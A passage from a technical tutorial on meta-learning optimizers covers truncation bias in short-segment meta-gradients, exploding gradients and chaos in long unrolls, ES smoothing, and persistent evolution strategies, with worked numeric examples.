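In the steep direction, a higher learning rate mainly adds noise, which reaches its new level within a few steps, so ten-step segments capture most of the harm. In the shallow direction, a higher rate speeds up progress, but this benefit builds up over the whole run, and ten-step segments capture about 6% of it. Even segments of 50 steps, a fifth of the run, give a gradient with the wrong sign. An outer loop that followed the ten-step gradients would settle at a rate of about 0.2, while the best fixed rate is about 0.42.

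### Adam's learning rate over 10,000 steps

Metz and colleagues found the same reversal in a real network. They tuned Adam's learning rate for a small two-layer network on MNIST, starting from 0.001, already close to the best value. They varied only the number of steps per segment and kept every inner run at 10,000 steps.

With short segments, the outer loop lowered the learning rate and the outer loss rose. With segments of 1,000 or 10,000 steps, it raised the rate and the loss fell. The sum of the short-segment gradients was anti-correlated with the true meta-gradient, so averaging over more segments would not have helped.

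Metz and colleagues also plotted the gradient from each segment over the course of a run. The first segments gave strongly negative gradients, which push the learning rate up. Later ones gave gradients slightly above zero, which push it down, and there were many more of them. The bowl shows the same pattern at a rate of 0.3 with $K=10$, where the first segment contributes −23.7 and each of the other 24 contributes between 2.6 and 3.0. Larger steps reduce the loss immediately early in a run, but later the quickest way to reduce it is to take smaller steps and let the noise settle. Large early steps also lower the losses thousands of steps later, but truncation leaves this effect out of the gradient, so the late segments' positive gradients can outweigh the early negative ones.

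The choice of outer optimizer does not explain the result. Metz and colleagues repeated the experiment with four configurations of Adam and two of SGD as the outer optimizer. All six showed a similar bias with short segments, though some runs with high outer learning rates diverged.

The problem also affected their learned optimizer. Outer training with fixed segments of 10 or 100 steps converged poorly, and with segments of 1,000 steps the results varied widely between random seeds. Exploding gradients are a separate problem with long segments. Their main procedure instead lengthened the segments gradually, from 50 steps to 10,000.

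### A task built to reverse the sign

It is hard to tell how much truncation contributes to a neural network's failure. In *Unbiased Online Recurrent Optimization*, Tallec and Ollivier (2017) designed a task called influence balancing in which truncation's contribution is clear. They compare the task to choosing the daily dose of a drug that helps at first and harms later.

The task has a row of 23 units and one parameter, $\theta$. At every step, each unit keeps half of its value and adds half of its right-hand neighbour's. The first 10 units also receive $+\theta$ and the last 13 receive $-\theta$. With $x_t$ for the row of values,

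$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + \theta\,(\underbrace{1,\dots,1}_{10},\underbrace{-1,\dots,-1}_{13})^\top, \qquad \ell_t = \tfrac12\big(x_t^{(1)}-1\big)^2,$$

where $A$ has $\tfrac12$ on the diagonal and just above it. The loss depends only on the leftmost unit, which should equal 1.

If $\theta$ stays fixed, the leftmost unit settles at $2\theta(10-13) = -6\theta$, so the right answer is $\theta=-\tfrac16$. But the negative signals start further from that unit than the positive ones, so a permanent increase of 1 in $\theta$ first raises the unit's value, by as much as 16.5 after about 19 steps. The value stays above its old level until about step 40, then falls below it, eventually settling 6 lower.

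A short segment contains only the rise. Once the system has settled, the truncated gradient is the current error times the sum of these responses over the segment. A signal needs only 23 steps to cross the row, but the sum stays positive until $K$ reaches about 110 because the negative tail must cancel what accumulated during the first 40 steps. With shorter segments, gradient descent moves $\theta$ away from the answer, and a smaller outer learning rate only slows the divergence.

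Published results differ on how long segments must be for truncation to work. Tallec and Ollivier report that segments need at least 200 steps, and in a companion paper, *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* (Tallec and Ollivier, 2017), lengths of 10 and 100 fail while 200 converges. Vicol and colleagues found that lengths of 1 and 10 fail but 100 moves $\theta$ in the right direction. They used a constant outer learning rate, while Tallec and Ollivier used a decaying one. A length of 100 is also close to the theoretical crossover, so the early part of the run could decide the outcome. The first segment has no earlier segments to ignore, so its gradient is exact for its own losses.

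The companion paper also shows that short segments can work if the gradient accounts for what they omit. Its method cuts the run at random points and, wherever it does not cut, divides the backward signal by the probability of not cutting. On average, this gives every pair its full weight. With segments averaging only 16 steps, shorter than the row, the method converged in all five runs. Random cuts alone would not be enough, because they drop long-delay pairs more often than short-delay ones. The correction makes the gradient noisier.

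Influence balancing is a worst case, and the same bias can matter much less on other tasks. Tallec and Ollivier also trained a recurrent network to predict the next character of English text, using segments of 50 characters. The test error was 1.43 bits per character with ordinary truncation and 1.40 with the corrected method.

### When the bias shrinks exponentially

There are also conditions under which short segments are enough. Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, studied a slightly different cut, in which the score is the loss of the finished network and backpropagation covers only the last $K$ steps. Their main result applies to an inner loop that runs plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ on a loss that is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature in every direction is at least some $\mu>0$. The curvature also has an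 upper limit $\beta$, and $\eta$ is at most $1/\beta$. If $g$ is the exact meta-gradient and $\hat g_K$ the truncated one, then

$$\|\hat g_K - g\| \;\le\; \frac{(1-\eta\mu)^K}{\eta\mu}\;\|\nabla_w \ell_{\text{val}}(w_T)\|\;B,$$

where $B$ is the largest direct effect of $\theta$ on any single omitted step.

Each matrix in the product for $M_{st}$ multiplies the length of a displacement by at most $1-\eta\mu$. The effect of an early change in $\theta$ therefore fades before the end of the run, and so do the omitted terms. The required $K$ grows only logarithmically with the desired accuracy.

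Exponential decay can still be very slow. The two-direction bowl meets the convexity condition, since it is strongly convex with $\mu=0.01$, yet a 50-step gradient has the wrong sign. At a learning rate of 0.3, the decay factor is 0.997 per step, so decaying to 1% takes about 1,500 steps, six times the length of the run. The problem comes from ill-conditioning, as it did with the greedy schedule.

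Neural networks fit these assumptions even less well. Their losses are not convex, and some directions have almost no curvature, so displacements along them barely shrink. Shaban and colleagues also give a version of the bound that requires strong convexity only around the last steps of the run. This version allows for each earlier step doubling a displacement, which adds a factor of $2^{T-K+1}$. With $T=10{,}000$ and $K=50$, that factor is $2^{9951}$, far too large for the bound to be useful. The learning rate poses another problem, because changing it directly changes each step in proportion to that step's gradient, and gradients are usually largest early in training, among the steps that this truncation omits.

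A stronger theorem shows that even one step of backpropagation can lead the outer loop to an exact stationary point, where the true meta-gradient is zero. One of its conditions is that any desired change in the weights must be reflected in the derivative with respect to $\theta$. This condition requires at least as many outer parameters as weights, so a single learning rate for a whole network cannot satisfy it. Shaban and colleagues conjecture that longer segments would allow a weaker condition.

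The theorem also restricts how the outer loss may depend directly on $\theta$, and they prove that it can fail without this restriction. A version of their counterexample has a single weight and an inner loss of $\tfrac12(w-\theta)^2$, so training moves $w$ towards $\theta$. The outer loss is $\tfrac12w^2+\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$. After a long run $w\approx\theta$, so the best choice is $\theta=\tfrac12$. Truncation leaves the derivative of the second term unchanged but multiplies that of the first by $1-(1-\eta)^K$. With $\eta=0.1$, the outer loop settles at 0.91 for $K=1$, 0.61 for $K=10$ and 0.501 for $K=50$. The bias shrinks quickly as $K$ grows, but more outer steps at the same $K$ do not remove it.

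In experiments by Shaban and colleagues, truncation often reduced performance only slightly. In one test, half of the labels in an MNIST training set were wrong, and the outer loop learned a weight for each of 5,000 examples so that a linear classifier could discount the mislabeled ones. Over inner runs of 100 steps, test accuracy was 87.5% with $K=1$, 88.1% with $K=5$ and 88.3% with full backpropagation, which took about twice as long as $K=5$. The truncated methods did not reach a stationary point, but the remaining error hardly affected accuracy.

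Another of their tests separates truncation bias from short-horizon bias. The task was to learn new handwritten characters from one example each, and the outer loop tuned the starting weights, the regularization and the inner learning rate. Inner runs of 50 steps with $K=1$ reached 97.7% accuracy, while single-step runs with exact gradients reached 96.6% after the same number of outer updates. Backpropagation covered only one step in both cases, so scoring the longer run helped even though its gradient was badly truncated.

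This experiment is also evidence that convexity matters, since the gradient error fell exponentially with $K$ only when a penalty kept the weights near a central value.

These results are compatible with the failures on MNIST and influence balancing. *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias* (2019), which studies recurrent networks, directly assumes that gradients decay quickly beyond the network's "memory" and uses this to bound the bias. But it is hard to know how long that memory is. In influence balancing, a signal dies out only after it crosses the row. In the bowl, the effect of a learning rate lasts longer than the run. A few late steps can reveal the effect of example weights and regularization strengths, because these mostly change where training ends up. A learning rate mostly changes how far training gets, which depends on every step.

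### Gradients that belong to no objective

It is tempting to say that a truncated outer loop minimizes a short-sighted objective in place of the intended one. With one outer parameter, that is literally true. Any continuous function of a single variable is the slope of another function, namely its own integral, so descending a truncated gradient $\hat g(\theta)$ minimizes

$$F(\theta)=\int^{\theta}\hat g(u)\,du.$$

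For the bowl with ten-step segments, $F$ has its minimum at a learning rate of about 0.2.

With two or more parameters, the truncated gradient may not be the gradient of any function. If $\hat g_a$ and $\hat g_b$ are the two components of a smooth function's gradient, then $\partial\hat g_a/\partial b$ must equal $\partial\hat g_b/\partial a$, since the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Metz and colleagues note that truncated gradients need not have this property.

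A run of two steps is enough to show it. Start at $w_0=1$ with the loss $\tfrac12w^2$, use learning rate $a$ for the first step and $b$ for the second, and score the sum of the two resulting losses. Then $w_1=1-a$ and $w_2=(1-a)(1-b)$. With $K=1$, the second segment treats $w_1$ as a constant, and the truncated gradient is

$$\hat g_a = -(1-a), \qquad \hat g_b = -(1-a)^2(1-b).$$

The first component does not depend on $b$, so $\partial\hat g_a/\partial b=0$. But $\partial\hat g_b/\partial a = 2(1-a)(1-b)$, which is zero only if one of the rates is 1. The exact gradient passes the test because its first component includes the term that truncation drops, $-(1-a)(1-b)^2$, which accounts for the effect of the first step on the second loss.

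Adding up the improvement that the truncated gradient predicts as both rates are raised from 0 to 0.5 gives 0.47 if $a$ is raised first and 0.75 if $b$ is raised first. The true improvement is 0.84 in either order. A function's change between two points doesn't depend on the path taken, so the truncated gradient is not the gradient of any objective.

In this example, the outer loop can still reach the lowest possible score, because the truncated gradient pushes $a$ towards 1, and at $a=1$ the first step removes all the error for any value of $b$. In general, though, following a vector field that is not the gradient of any function may not lead to a minimum, and the path can circle instead of converging. Where it ends may also depend on the outer optimizer, which is why Metz and colleagues tested several. Short-horizon bias does not create this problem, since the exact gradients of $L_H$ are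 all gradients of the same function.

The word "myopic" therefore describes the behaviour of a truncated outer loop well enough, but the loop may not be optimizing any myopic objective. Such an objective isn't guaranteed to exist, because a learned optimizer has far more than two parameters.

### Settings that work only in the run that produced them

Splitting a run into segments creates another problem because the outer loop can update $\theta$ many times during the run. By the last segment, the weights reflect every earlier value of $\theta$, but the outer loop returns only the final one. Vicol and colleagues call this dependence on history hysteresis. It affects any method that updates $\theta$ during a run, including methods without truncation bias. Small outer learning rates reduce it but slow outer training, and removing it entirely requires a complete new run for every update.

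On the bowl, the plateau schedule in the previous section ended at a learning rate of 1/53, with an excess loss of 0.073. Training from scratch at that final rate for 250 steps would give a loss of 0.46. The rate was right for the end of that run, after 200 steps at 0.5 had made most of the progress in the shallow direction.

The gap can be wider when many different weights fit the training data equally well. In *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) show that cold-start methods, which retrain the inner model from the same starting point after each outer update, can reach quite different solutions from warm-start methods, which continue from the current weights. Warm-started weights can also store a lot of information about the outer objective, even when there are few outer parameters.

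This can happen in a model with two weights that predicts $w\cdot x$ for an input $x$. Let $\theta$ be the single training example that the outer loop supplies. The goal is to predict 1 for both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Starting from $w=(0,0)$, the outer loop supplies the first input until the model fits it, which gives $w=(1,0)$. It then supplies the second, and training moves $w$ to $(1,1)$ without changing the first weight. The model now predicts both correctly, although $\theta$ never held more than one example. Retraining from scratch on the final $\theta$ gives $w=(0,1)$, which predicts 0 for the first input.

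Whether this counts as a failure depends on the outer loop's goal. If the goal is to train a single network, the warm-started weights are the desired result, so this isn't a failure. But a learned optimizer has to work on new runs with newly initialized weights, so the relevant test is a cold start.

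## Why long unrolls give exploding gradients

Backpropagating through the whole run removes the truncation bias that can give short segments a meta-gradient with the wrong sign, and REPLAY has reduced the memory this needs. But the exact gradient of a long run is often too large or too erratic to use.

### One factor for every step

The cause lies in the recursion for $z_t$, the sensitivity of the weights to the learning rate. Write $g_t$ for the gradient $\nabla\ell(w_t)$ and $C_t$ for the matrix of second derivatives at step $t$, the Hessian. (Most papers call it $H$, which here means the training horizon.) In this notation, the recursion reads

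$$z_{t+1}=(I-\theta C_t)\,z_t-g_t,\qquad z_0=0.$$

Substituting each line into the next produces

$$z_1=-g_0,\qquad z_2=-(I-\theta C_1)g_0-g_1,$$
$$z_3=-(I-\theta C_2)(I-\theta C_1)g_0-(I-\theta C_2)g_1-g_2,$$

and so on. After $T$ steps, the chain rule gives the derivative of the final loss:

$$\frac{d\ell(w_T)}{d\theta}=-\,g_T^\top\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\Big[(I-\theta C_{T-1})\cdots(I-\theta C_{i+1})\Big]g_i .$$

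The term for the first step contains a factor for every later step of the run. With a single weight of curvature $c$, each factor is just the number $1-\theta c$, and if that number stays constant the product is a power of it:

| Factor | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.63 | 131.5 | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.0059 | 5.3 × 10⁻²³ |

In an ordinary valley with $\theta c=0.05$, the factor $1-\theta c$ is 0.95. Its absolute value can exceed 1 in two ways. Negative curvature, as at the top of a hill, makes the factor greater than 1. A learning rate above $2/c$ makes it less than $-1$, and networks trained at a constant learning rate tend to stay near that limit.

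With many weights, the product can grow in some directions and shrink in others. After 1,000 steps, a direction with a factor of 1.05 has grown about $3\times10^{43}$ times as much as one with a factor of 0.95, so its contribution dominates. Averaging over more runs is a poor way to reduce the noise, which falls only with the square root of the number of runs. At 1.05 per step, the product grows a thousandfold every 142 steps, and offsetting a thousandfold increase in noise takes a million times as many runs.

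### Explosion on a simple bowl

A gradient can explode even when the meta-objective has an ideal shape. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Guarantees for Tuning the Step Size using a Learning-to-Learn Approach*, proved this for gradient descent without noise on a fixed bowl. With curvatures $h_i$ and starting weights $w_{0,i}$, the final loss and its slope are

$$L_T(\theta)=\tfrac12\sum_i h_i w_{0,i}^2(1-\theta h_i)^{2T},$$
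$$L_T'(\theta)=-T\sum_i h_i^2 w_{0,i}^2(1-\theta h_i)^{2T-1}.$$

The exponent is about $2T$ because the final gradient $g_T$ shrinks or grows along with the product. $L_T$ is strictly convex in $\theta$ with a single minimum, but its slope is exponentially small in $T$ at every positive learning rate below $2/h_{\max}$ and exponentially large above it, where $h_{\max}$ is the largest curvature.

With curvatures of 1 and 0.01, squared starting weights of ½ each, and 1,000 steps, the slope is about $-4\times10^{-19}$ at a learning rate of 1.95 and about $10^{45}$ at 2.05. The second slope is too large for 32-bit floating point. No single outer learning rate could work at both values.

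Wang and colleagues instead minimize $\frac1T\log L_T$, which has the same best $\theta$ but slopes of $-0.02$ and $1.9$ in the example. They prove that outer gradient descent on this objective converges to the best learning rate if its $k$-th step has size $1/\sqrt{k}$. Ordinary backpropagation can still fail because it computes the slope of the logarithm as a ratio of two exponentially large or small numbers, both of which overflow at 2.05. Wang and colleagues confirmed that this can break standard differentiation software, while meta-training succeeds with a formula that cancels the common factor before dividing. That formula depends on the exact solution for the bowl, and neural networks have no such solution. With several tasks, the logarithm also changes the objective, since the setting with the best average log loss may not have the best average loss.

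On the bowl, the gradient explodes only where training diverges, and there it correctly pushes the learning rate down. Training a neural network can amplify small changes to the weights even when the run succeeds. In *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) trained a network of 4,810 weights on small images of digits until its training loss was almost zero. They computed the derivative of the final weights with respect to the initial ones, which is the full product for the run, including momentum. Training magnified displacements along about 500 directions, some by orders of magnitude, whereas no direction would grow on a convex loss with a stable learning rate. It left about 3,000 directions almost unchanged and shrank about 750.

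Changing the learning rate at the first step displaces the weights slightly, and any part of that displacement along a magnified direction grows in the same way. The derivative's linear prediction is also accurate over a shorter distance along magnified directions. It broke down along the most magnified direction once the initial displacement reached somewhere between 0.1 and 1, but stayed accurate up to 1,000 along a typical unchanged direction.

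### Nearby settings, different networks

Such extreme sensitivity is characteristic of chaos and is usually measured by the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two almost identical starting points separate. If the separation grows by a constant factor of 1.05 per step, the exponent is $\log 1.05$, or about 0.049. *Position* (2026), which concerns time-series models, points out that the same matrix product appears in the gradient and in the definition of the exponent, so gradients through a chaotic process must diverge as the run lengthens. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) estimated the exponent for small networks during training and, in one example, found exponential separation for about 30 epochs (passes through the data).

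Metz and colleagues' 2019 paper on learned optimizers contains a one-weight example. The loss is

$$\ell(w)=(w-4)(w-3)\,w^2,$$

which has a minimum of 0 at $w=0$ and a lower one of about $-3.1$ near $w=3.57$, with a hill between them. Training starts at $w=-1.2$ and uses momentum, which is the outer parameter. With low momentum, the weight settles in the first valley. Slightly more carries it over the hill into the second, and more still makes it swing between the two before settling.

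The loss varies smoothly with the momentum after a few steps, but after many steps it is nearly discontinuous, with almost flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. At a jump, the weight has stayed near the hilltop for many steps, where negative curvature makes the factors exceed 1, so the gradient is enormous. On the flat stretches, the weight has already settled in one valley, so the gradient is close to zero and gives almost no information about the other valley.

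In a second demonstration, Metz and colleagues fixed every source of randomness and trained a two-layer network with Adam for only 40 steps at each of 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484. The training paths began close together and then separated, and learning rates that differed by at most 1% produced drastically different networks. However, these rates are very high for Adam; in the truncation experiment described earlier, 0.001 was close to the best. The demonstration therefore shows that chaotic regions exist, but it doesn't establish that well-tuned training lies inside one.

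In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) studied how common such regions are for a learned optimizer. They used the architecture from the 2019 work to train a small network on a fixed batch of MNIST images, so the runs again contained no randomness. The meta-objective was the average log loss over the unroll. As they moved the optimizer's parameters along a line, the meta-objective varied smoothly for short unrolls, but for longer ones it was smooth in some stretches and sharply jagged in others.

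Metz and colleagues found flat, well-behaved surfaces along many of the directions they tried, and they picked the published example from ten candidates because it showed the instability clearly. Even in that example, the variance of the meta-gradient grew only modestly with unroll length at some points and exponentially at others. Long unrolls are therefore usable in parts of the space of $\theta$, but an outer loop that starts in a stable part may not stay there. Metz and colleagues note that optimization generally moves systems towards instability.

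They credit earlier work by Pearlmutter in 1996 and by Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams in 2015 with showing chaotic dynamics in optimization.

The same 2021 paper describes a simulated four-legged robot trained by backpropagation to walk over 400 time steps. Differentiating through all 400 steps failed despite an extensive search over training settings. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each gradient, did not make this work at any setting tried. With very short segments, the robot usually learned to lunge a short distance and stay on its feet. It learned to walk only within a narrow range of intermediate segment lengths.

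### Smoothing the meta-objective

If the meta-objective $L$ is jagged, the outer loop can instead minimize the smoothed version introduced alongside ES, $\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E[L(\theta+\epsilon)]$. This average is smooth even where $L$ jumps. Metz and colleagues used it in 2019 with a perturbation variance of $\sigma^2=0.01$ in each coordinate.

The gradient of $\mathcal L$ can still be hard to estimate. One estimator backpropagates through runs at several perturbed values of $\theta$ and averages the resulting gradients. The other, ES, uses only the scores from such runs. Both give the gradient of $\mathcal L$ on average, but a few enormous slopes in the jagged function $L$ can dominate the first. If scores never exceed $B$ in absolute value, the variance of a single ES estimate is at most $B^2/\sigma^2$ in each coordinate, however jagged $L$ is. But ES does worse with many parameters,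 because it is hard to tell from a score which of a thousand perturbed parameters caused it. Backpropagation is therefore far more precise on a smooth surface.

Metz and colleagues combined the two, weighting each by the inverse of its estimated variance $v$:

$$\hat g=\frac{\hat g_{\text{BP}}/v_{\text{BP}}+\hat g_{\text{ES}}/v_{\text{ES}}}{1/v_{\text{BP}}+1/v_{\text{ES}}}.$$

Early in outer training, the backpropagated estimate had about 100,000 times less variance than ES, so it received almost all of the weight. Later its variance was about $10^{20}$ times greater than that of ES, so the combined estimate was almost entirely ES. The switch needs no schedule because the weights depend on the measured variances. Estimating the variances from the same samples as the gradients can introduce a bias, but Metz and colleagues found that doing so worked well in practice.

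They used this estimator to train an optimizer for small convolutional networks over 10,000 inner steps, with segments that gradually lengthened. On most held-out image tasks, the learned optimizer beat a version of Adam with eight tuned settings, including learning-rate decay and regularization. Versions that used only backpropagation, only ES, or fixed segment lengths did worse than the full method, even though all versions ran the same total number of inner steps. The full method's results still varied somewhat between random seeds.

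Smoothing also changes the objective. Suppose that the outer loss is $L=-\theta$ up to $\theta=1$, where training diverges and the loss jumps to 10. The best setting is just below 1. With $\sigma=0.1$, as in the 2019 experiments, the smoothed objective has its minimum at about 0.72, because perturbations from values closer to 1 cross it too often. With $\sigma=0.01$, the minimum is at about 0.97. This safety margin may be useful if robustness matters, but a finished optimizer runs without perturbations, so the outer loop gives up some performance for a margin that was not in the original objective. A smaller $\sigma$ reduces the margin but increases the variance of ES.

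The 2021 experiment shows that smoothing alone is not enough. The learned optimizer's meta-objective looked smooth everywhere along the line when averaged over perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.01, but the variance of the backpropagated gradient still exploded at some points.

### Sharing settings across steps

Noise is a separate problem when every inner step has its own learning rate. The derivative with respect to a single step's rate varies greatly between runs, mainly because the initial weights and the order of the batches differ. Micaelli and Storkey reduce this noise by using the same rate for $W$ neighbouring steps, which is equivalent to averaging the gradients for those steps.

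Let $E_1$ be the mean squared error without sharing, $\rho$ the largest correlation between the gradients of any two steps, and $\delta$ the most that the average gradient can change from one step to the next. Assuming that the gradients are approximately normally distributed, Micaelli and Storkey prove that

$$E_W\le\frac{1+\rho(W-1)}{W}\,E_1+\frac{\delta^2(W^2-1)}{12}.$$

Averaging reduces the first term, most effectively when the gradients are uncorrelated. The second term comes from forcing steps that need different rates to share one.

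In an experiment with 100 random seeds on a small network trained for 250 steps on images of house numbers, a window of 50 steps gave the lowest measured error. For the measured values $E_1\approx0.25$ and $\delta\approx0.08$, the bound is lowest at a window of only about 6 steps, even with no correlation. The bound explains the trade-off but overestimates the error of long windows too much to be used for choosing $W$.

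In runs of about 500 steps where each step had its own learning rate, gradients computed through the whole run produced good schedules on MNIST. On the house-number dataset, they made the learning rates far too high, the opposite of the short-horizon error. A single large rate makes the gradients for neighbouring steps noisier, so the error can compound. Sharing each rate across about 50 steps fixed this, and the learned schedule beat a reasonable cosine schedule.

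On the CIFAR-10 run of about 10,000 steps described earlier, the method tuned seven learning rates, one momentum value and one weight-decay value. It matched the best known settings in 3 hours, compared with 60 hours for the next best method, a search that combines trial runs of different lengths. In this comparison, the outer loop ignored the size of each gradient, moving each setting by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign and halving that amount whenever the sign flipped. This removes the scale problem that Wang and colleagues describe, as long as the sign is right.

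A learned optimizer already uses the same $\theta$ at every step, so sharing parameters across steps would add little further benefit. The forward computation is also limited to about 1,000 outer parameters for a 16-layer network on a 12 GB GPU.

### Choosing training routines with usable gradients

REPLAY often gave infinite gradients on standard training routines. Engstrom and colleagues attribute this to a meta-objective whose slope changes too abruptly. They call a routine without this problem metasmooth.

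Their test needs three training runs and no meta-gradient. The runs use outer parameters $\theta$, $\theta+\eta v$ and $\theta+2\eta v$, where $v$ is a random direction and $\eta$ a small step. If the final weights are $w^{(0)}$, $w^{(1)}$ and $w^{(2)}$, the score is

$$S=\frac{\sum_j d_j\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(w^{(1)}_j-w^{(0)}_j\big)\operatorname{sign}\!\big(w^{(2)}_j-w^{(1)}_j\big)}{\sum_j d_j},$$

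with $d_j=|w^{(2)}_j-w^{(0)}_j|$. A score of 1 means that every weight that changed kept moving in the same direction, as it would on a gentle slope. Erratic reversals lower the score.

For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, it was crucial to normalize activations before each nonlinearity instead of after it, and to scale down the network's final output. Batch size and network width also mattered. The smoothest routines came close to the best accuracy, and smoothness strongly predicted how well meta-gradients could change the final loss.

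Engstrom and colleagues used such a routine to learn a complete learning-rate schedule, starting from a constant rate. After 50 outer steps, the schedule matched the best of more than 1,000 tried in a grid search. They do not recommend the method for tuning so few settings, since grid search can run in parallel and meta-gradient steps cannot. The result is still an informative test of long meta-gradients, because a learning rate acts only through the training path. The outer loop again used only the signs of the gradients.

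With this approach, the outer loop optimizes a modified training routine, so its results may transfer only partly to the original. In one experiment, Engstrom and colleagues altered 2.5% of the training images to damage the resulting classifier as much as possible. Accuracy fell by about 14 percentage points under the smooth routine they had differentiated through. Most of the effect transferred to a standard routine, where the same images reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%.

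Later work mostly uses these gradients to study or choose training data. *MAGIC* (2025) computes how each training example affects a model's output, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) calls its predictions of the effect of removing examples nearly perfect. This is good evidence that a full-run gradient can predict the effects of changes large enough to be useful. However, MAGIC fixes the initial weights and the data order, so it predicts a change to one particular run, while an outer loop for a learned optimizer has to find settings that work across many runs. *GUILD* (2026) applies the same method to robot-style imitation learning, differentiating through the training of a policy to find which demonstrations helped.

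The smoothness condition still applies in recent work. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the running quantity in the backward pass overflows over a full run, and that whether the results are valid depends on the training recipe. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) uses meta-gradients through a target model's training as a reward for a second model, which generates the training text. The method worked only with Adam in the inner loop, even with a single inner step, although the supporting theory assumes plain gradient descent.

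Some later methods again differentiate through segments of the training run, though long ones. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learn weights for the examples used to train reward models, which score language models' answers. Depending on the experiment, they differentiate through the whole run, or through a tenth or a twentieth of it at a time. They use shorter segments to get more outer updates per run. On science and coding questions, the learned weights cut test loss by 15% compared with equal weights, to 0.578, while the best method that selected a subset of the data reached 0.619. Segments close to a single step did much worse, and Driss and colleagues suggest that this may explain some earlier failures of learned data weights.

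These successes depend on an inner optimizer that engineers chose in advance and could replace if its gradients exploded. When the outer parameters are example weights, they also affect the factors $I-\theta C_t$ only indirectly. A learned optimizer's parameters define the update rule, so each outer update changes every factor in the product and can turn a smooth training routine into a chaotic one. Engineers also can't simply forbid large steps, because fast training often needs learning rates near the limit of stability. Celo2 avoids the product by using persistent evolution strategies instead of backpropagation.

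## Persistent evolution strategies: short segments without truncation bias

Persistent evolution strategies (PES) keep the short segments and smoothing of ordinary ES but restore the effects that truncation drops. PES can therefore be used to test directly whether truncation bias makes an outer loop fail. If it does, removing the bias without lengthening the segments should fix the failure.

### One copy of θ per segment

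Divide a run of $T$ steps into $J = T/K$ segments, and this time give each segment, rather than each step, its own copy of the outer parameters, $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_J$. The total loss $L_j$ over segment $j$ depends only on the copies up to $\theta_j$, and the full meta-gradient is again a sum over the copies:

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \sum_{i=1}^{J}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}.$$

Vicol and colleagues estimate this sum by applying ES to all the copies at once. Copy $i$ gets its own independent perturbation $\epsilon_i$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and multiplying the total loss by $\epsilon_i/\sigma^2$ estimates the derivative for that copy. Adding the estimates gives

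$$g^{\text{PES}} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{J}\epsilon_i\Big)\sum_{j=1}^{J}L_j\Big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{J}\xi_j L_j\Big],\qquad \xi_j=\epsilon_1+\dots+\epsilon_j.$$

The second equality drops every product $\epsilon_i L_j$ with $i>j$. Segment $j$ ends before the program draws $\epsilon_i$, so $\epsilon_i$ and $L_j$ are independent and their product averages to zero. The remaining terms can be computed segment by segment, because $\xi_j$ and $L_j$ are known by the time segment $j$ ends.

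Multiplying $L_j$ by $\epsilon_i$ recovers, on average, the block in row $i$ and column $j$ of the triangular matrix from the earlier section. Multiplying $L_j$ by the accumulated perturbation $\xi_j$ recovers the whole column, including the blocks above the diagonal that truncation omits.

In practice, the outer loop follows $N$ perturbed inner runs, called particles, in pairs with opposite perturbations. The two algorithms differ in only a few lines:

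| Stage | Truncated ES | PES |
|---|---|---|
| Start of run | Store one shared state | Store a state for each particle and set each $\xi^{(i)}$ to 0 |
| 1. Perturb | Draw $\epsilon^{(i)}$ for each particle | Draw $\epsilon^{(i)}$ for each particle |
| 2. Run $K$ steps with $\theta+\epsilon^{(i)}$ | Start every particle from the shared state | Continue each particle from its own state |
| 3. Accumulate | (nothing) | Add $\epsilon^{(i)}$ to $\xi^{(i)}$ |
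| 4. Estimate | $\frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_i \epsilon^{(i)}L^{(i)}$ | $\frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_i \xi^{(i)}L^{(i)}$ |
| 5. Carry over | Discard the particles; advance the shared state $K$ steps with plain $\theta$ | Keep every particle's state |
| 6. Update | Change $\theta$, return to 1 | Change $\theta$, return to 1 |

At the end of the inner run, PES resets the states and the accumulators together. To target the final loss instead of the sum of losses, the outer loop scores each segment by the change in loss across it.

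### Two segments by hand

Suppose a run has two segments and one outer parameter, $\theta$. Adding one unit to $\theta$ in the first segment raises that segment's loss by 1 and lowers the second segment's loss by 3. Adding one unit in the second segment raises the second segment's loss by 1. The true derivative of the total loss is $1-3+1=-1$, so the outer loop should raise $\theta$. Truncation drops the $-3$, which leaves a derivative of 2, so the outer loop lowers $\theta$ instead.

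To keep the arithmetic simple, let the perturbations be coin flips of $\pm0.1$ instead of normal draws, and follow one pair of particles. In the first segment, one particle draws $+0.1$ and its partner gets $-0.1$. Their losses differ by 0.2. Multiplying by $\xi_1=0.1$ and dividing by $2\sigma^2=0.02$ gives an estimate of 1. In the second segment, the first particle is equally likely to draw $+0.1$ or $-0.1$:

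| | Draws $+0.1$ | Draws $-0.1$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated perturbation $\xi_2$ | 0.2 | 0 | |
| Loss difference in segment 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 | |
| PES estimate, segment 2 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| PES estimate, whole run | −3 | 1 | **−1** |
| Truncated ES estimate, whole run | 2 | 2 | **2** |

The PES estimates average to the correct gradient, while truncated ES gives a wrong value every time. Keeping the particles' states does not remove the bias by itself. If the outer loop kept them but multiplied the second loss difference by only the new draw, the second segment's estimates would be −2 and 4, and the total would again average 2.

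The example also shows the price. The individual PES estimates are −3 and 1, and one of them has the wrong sign.

### What the estimate is unbiased for

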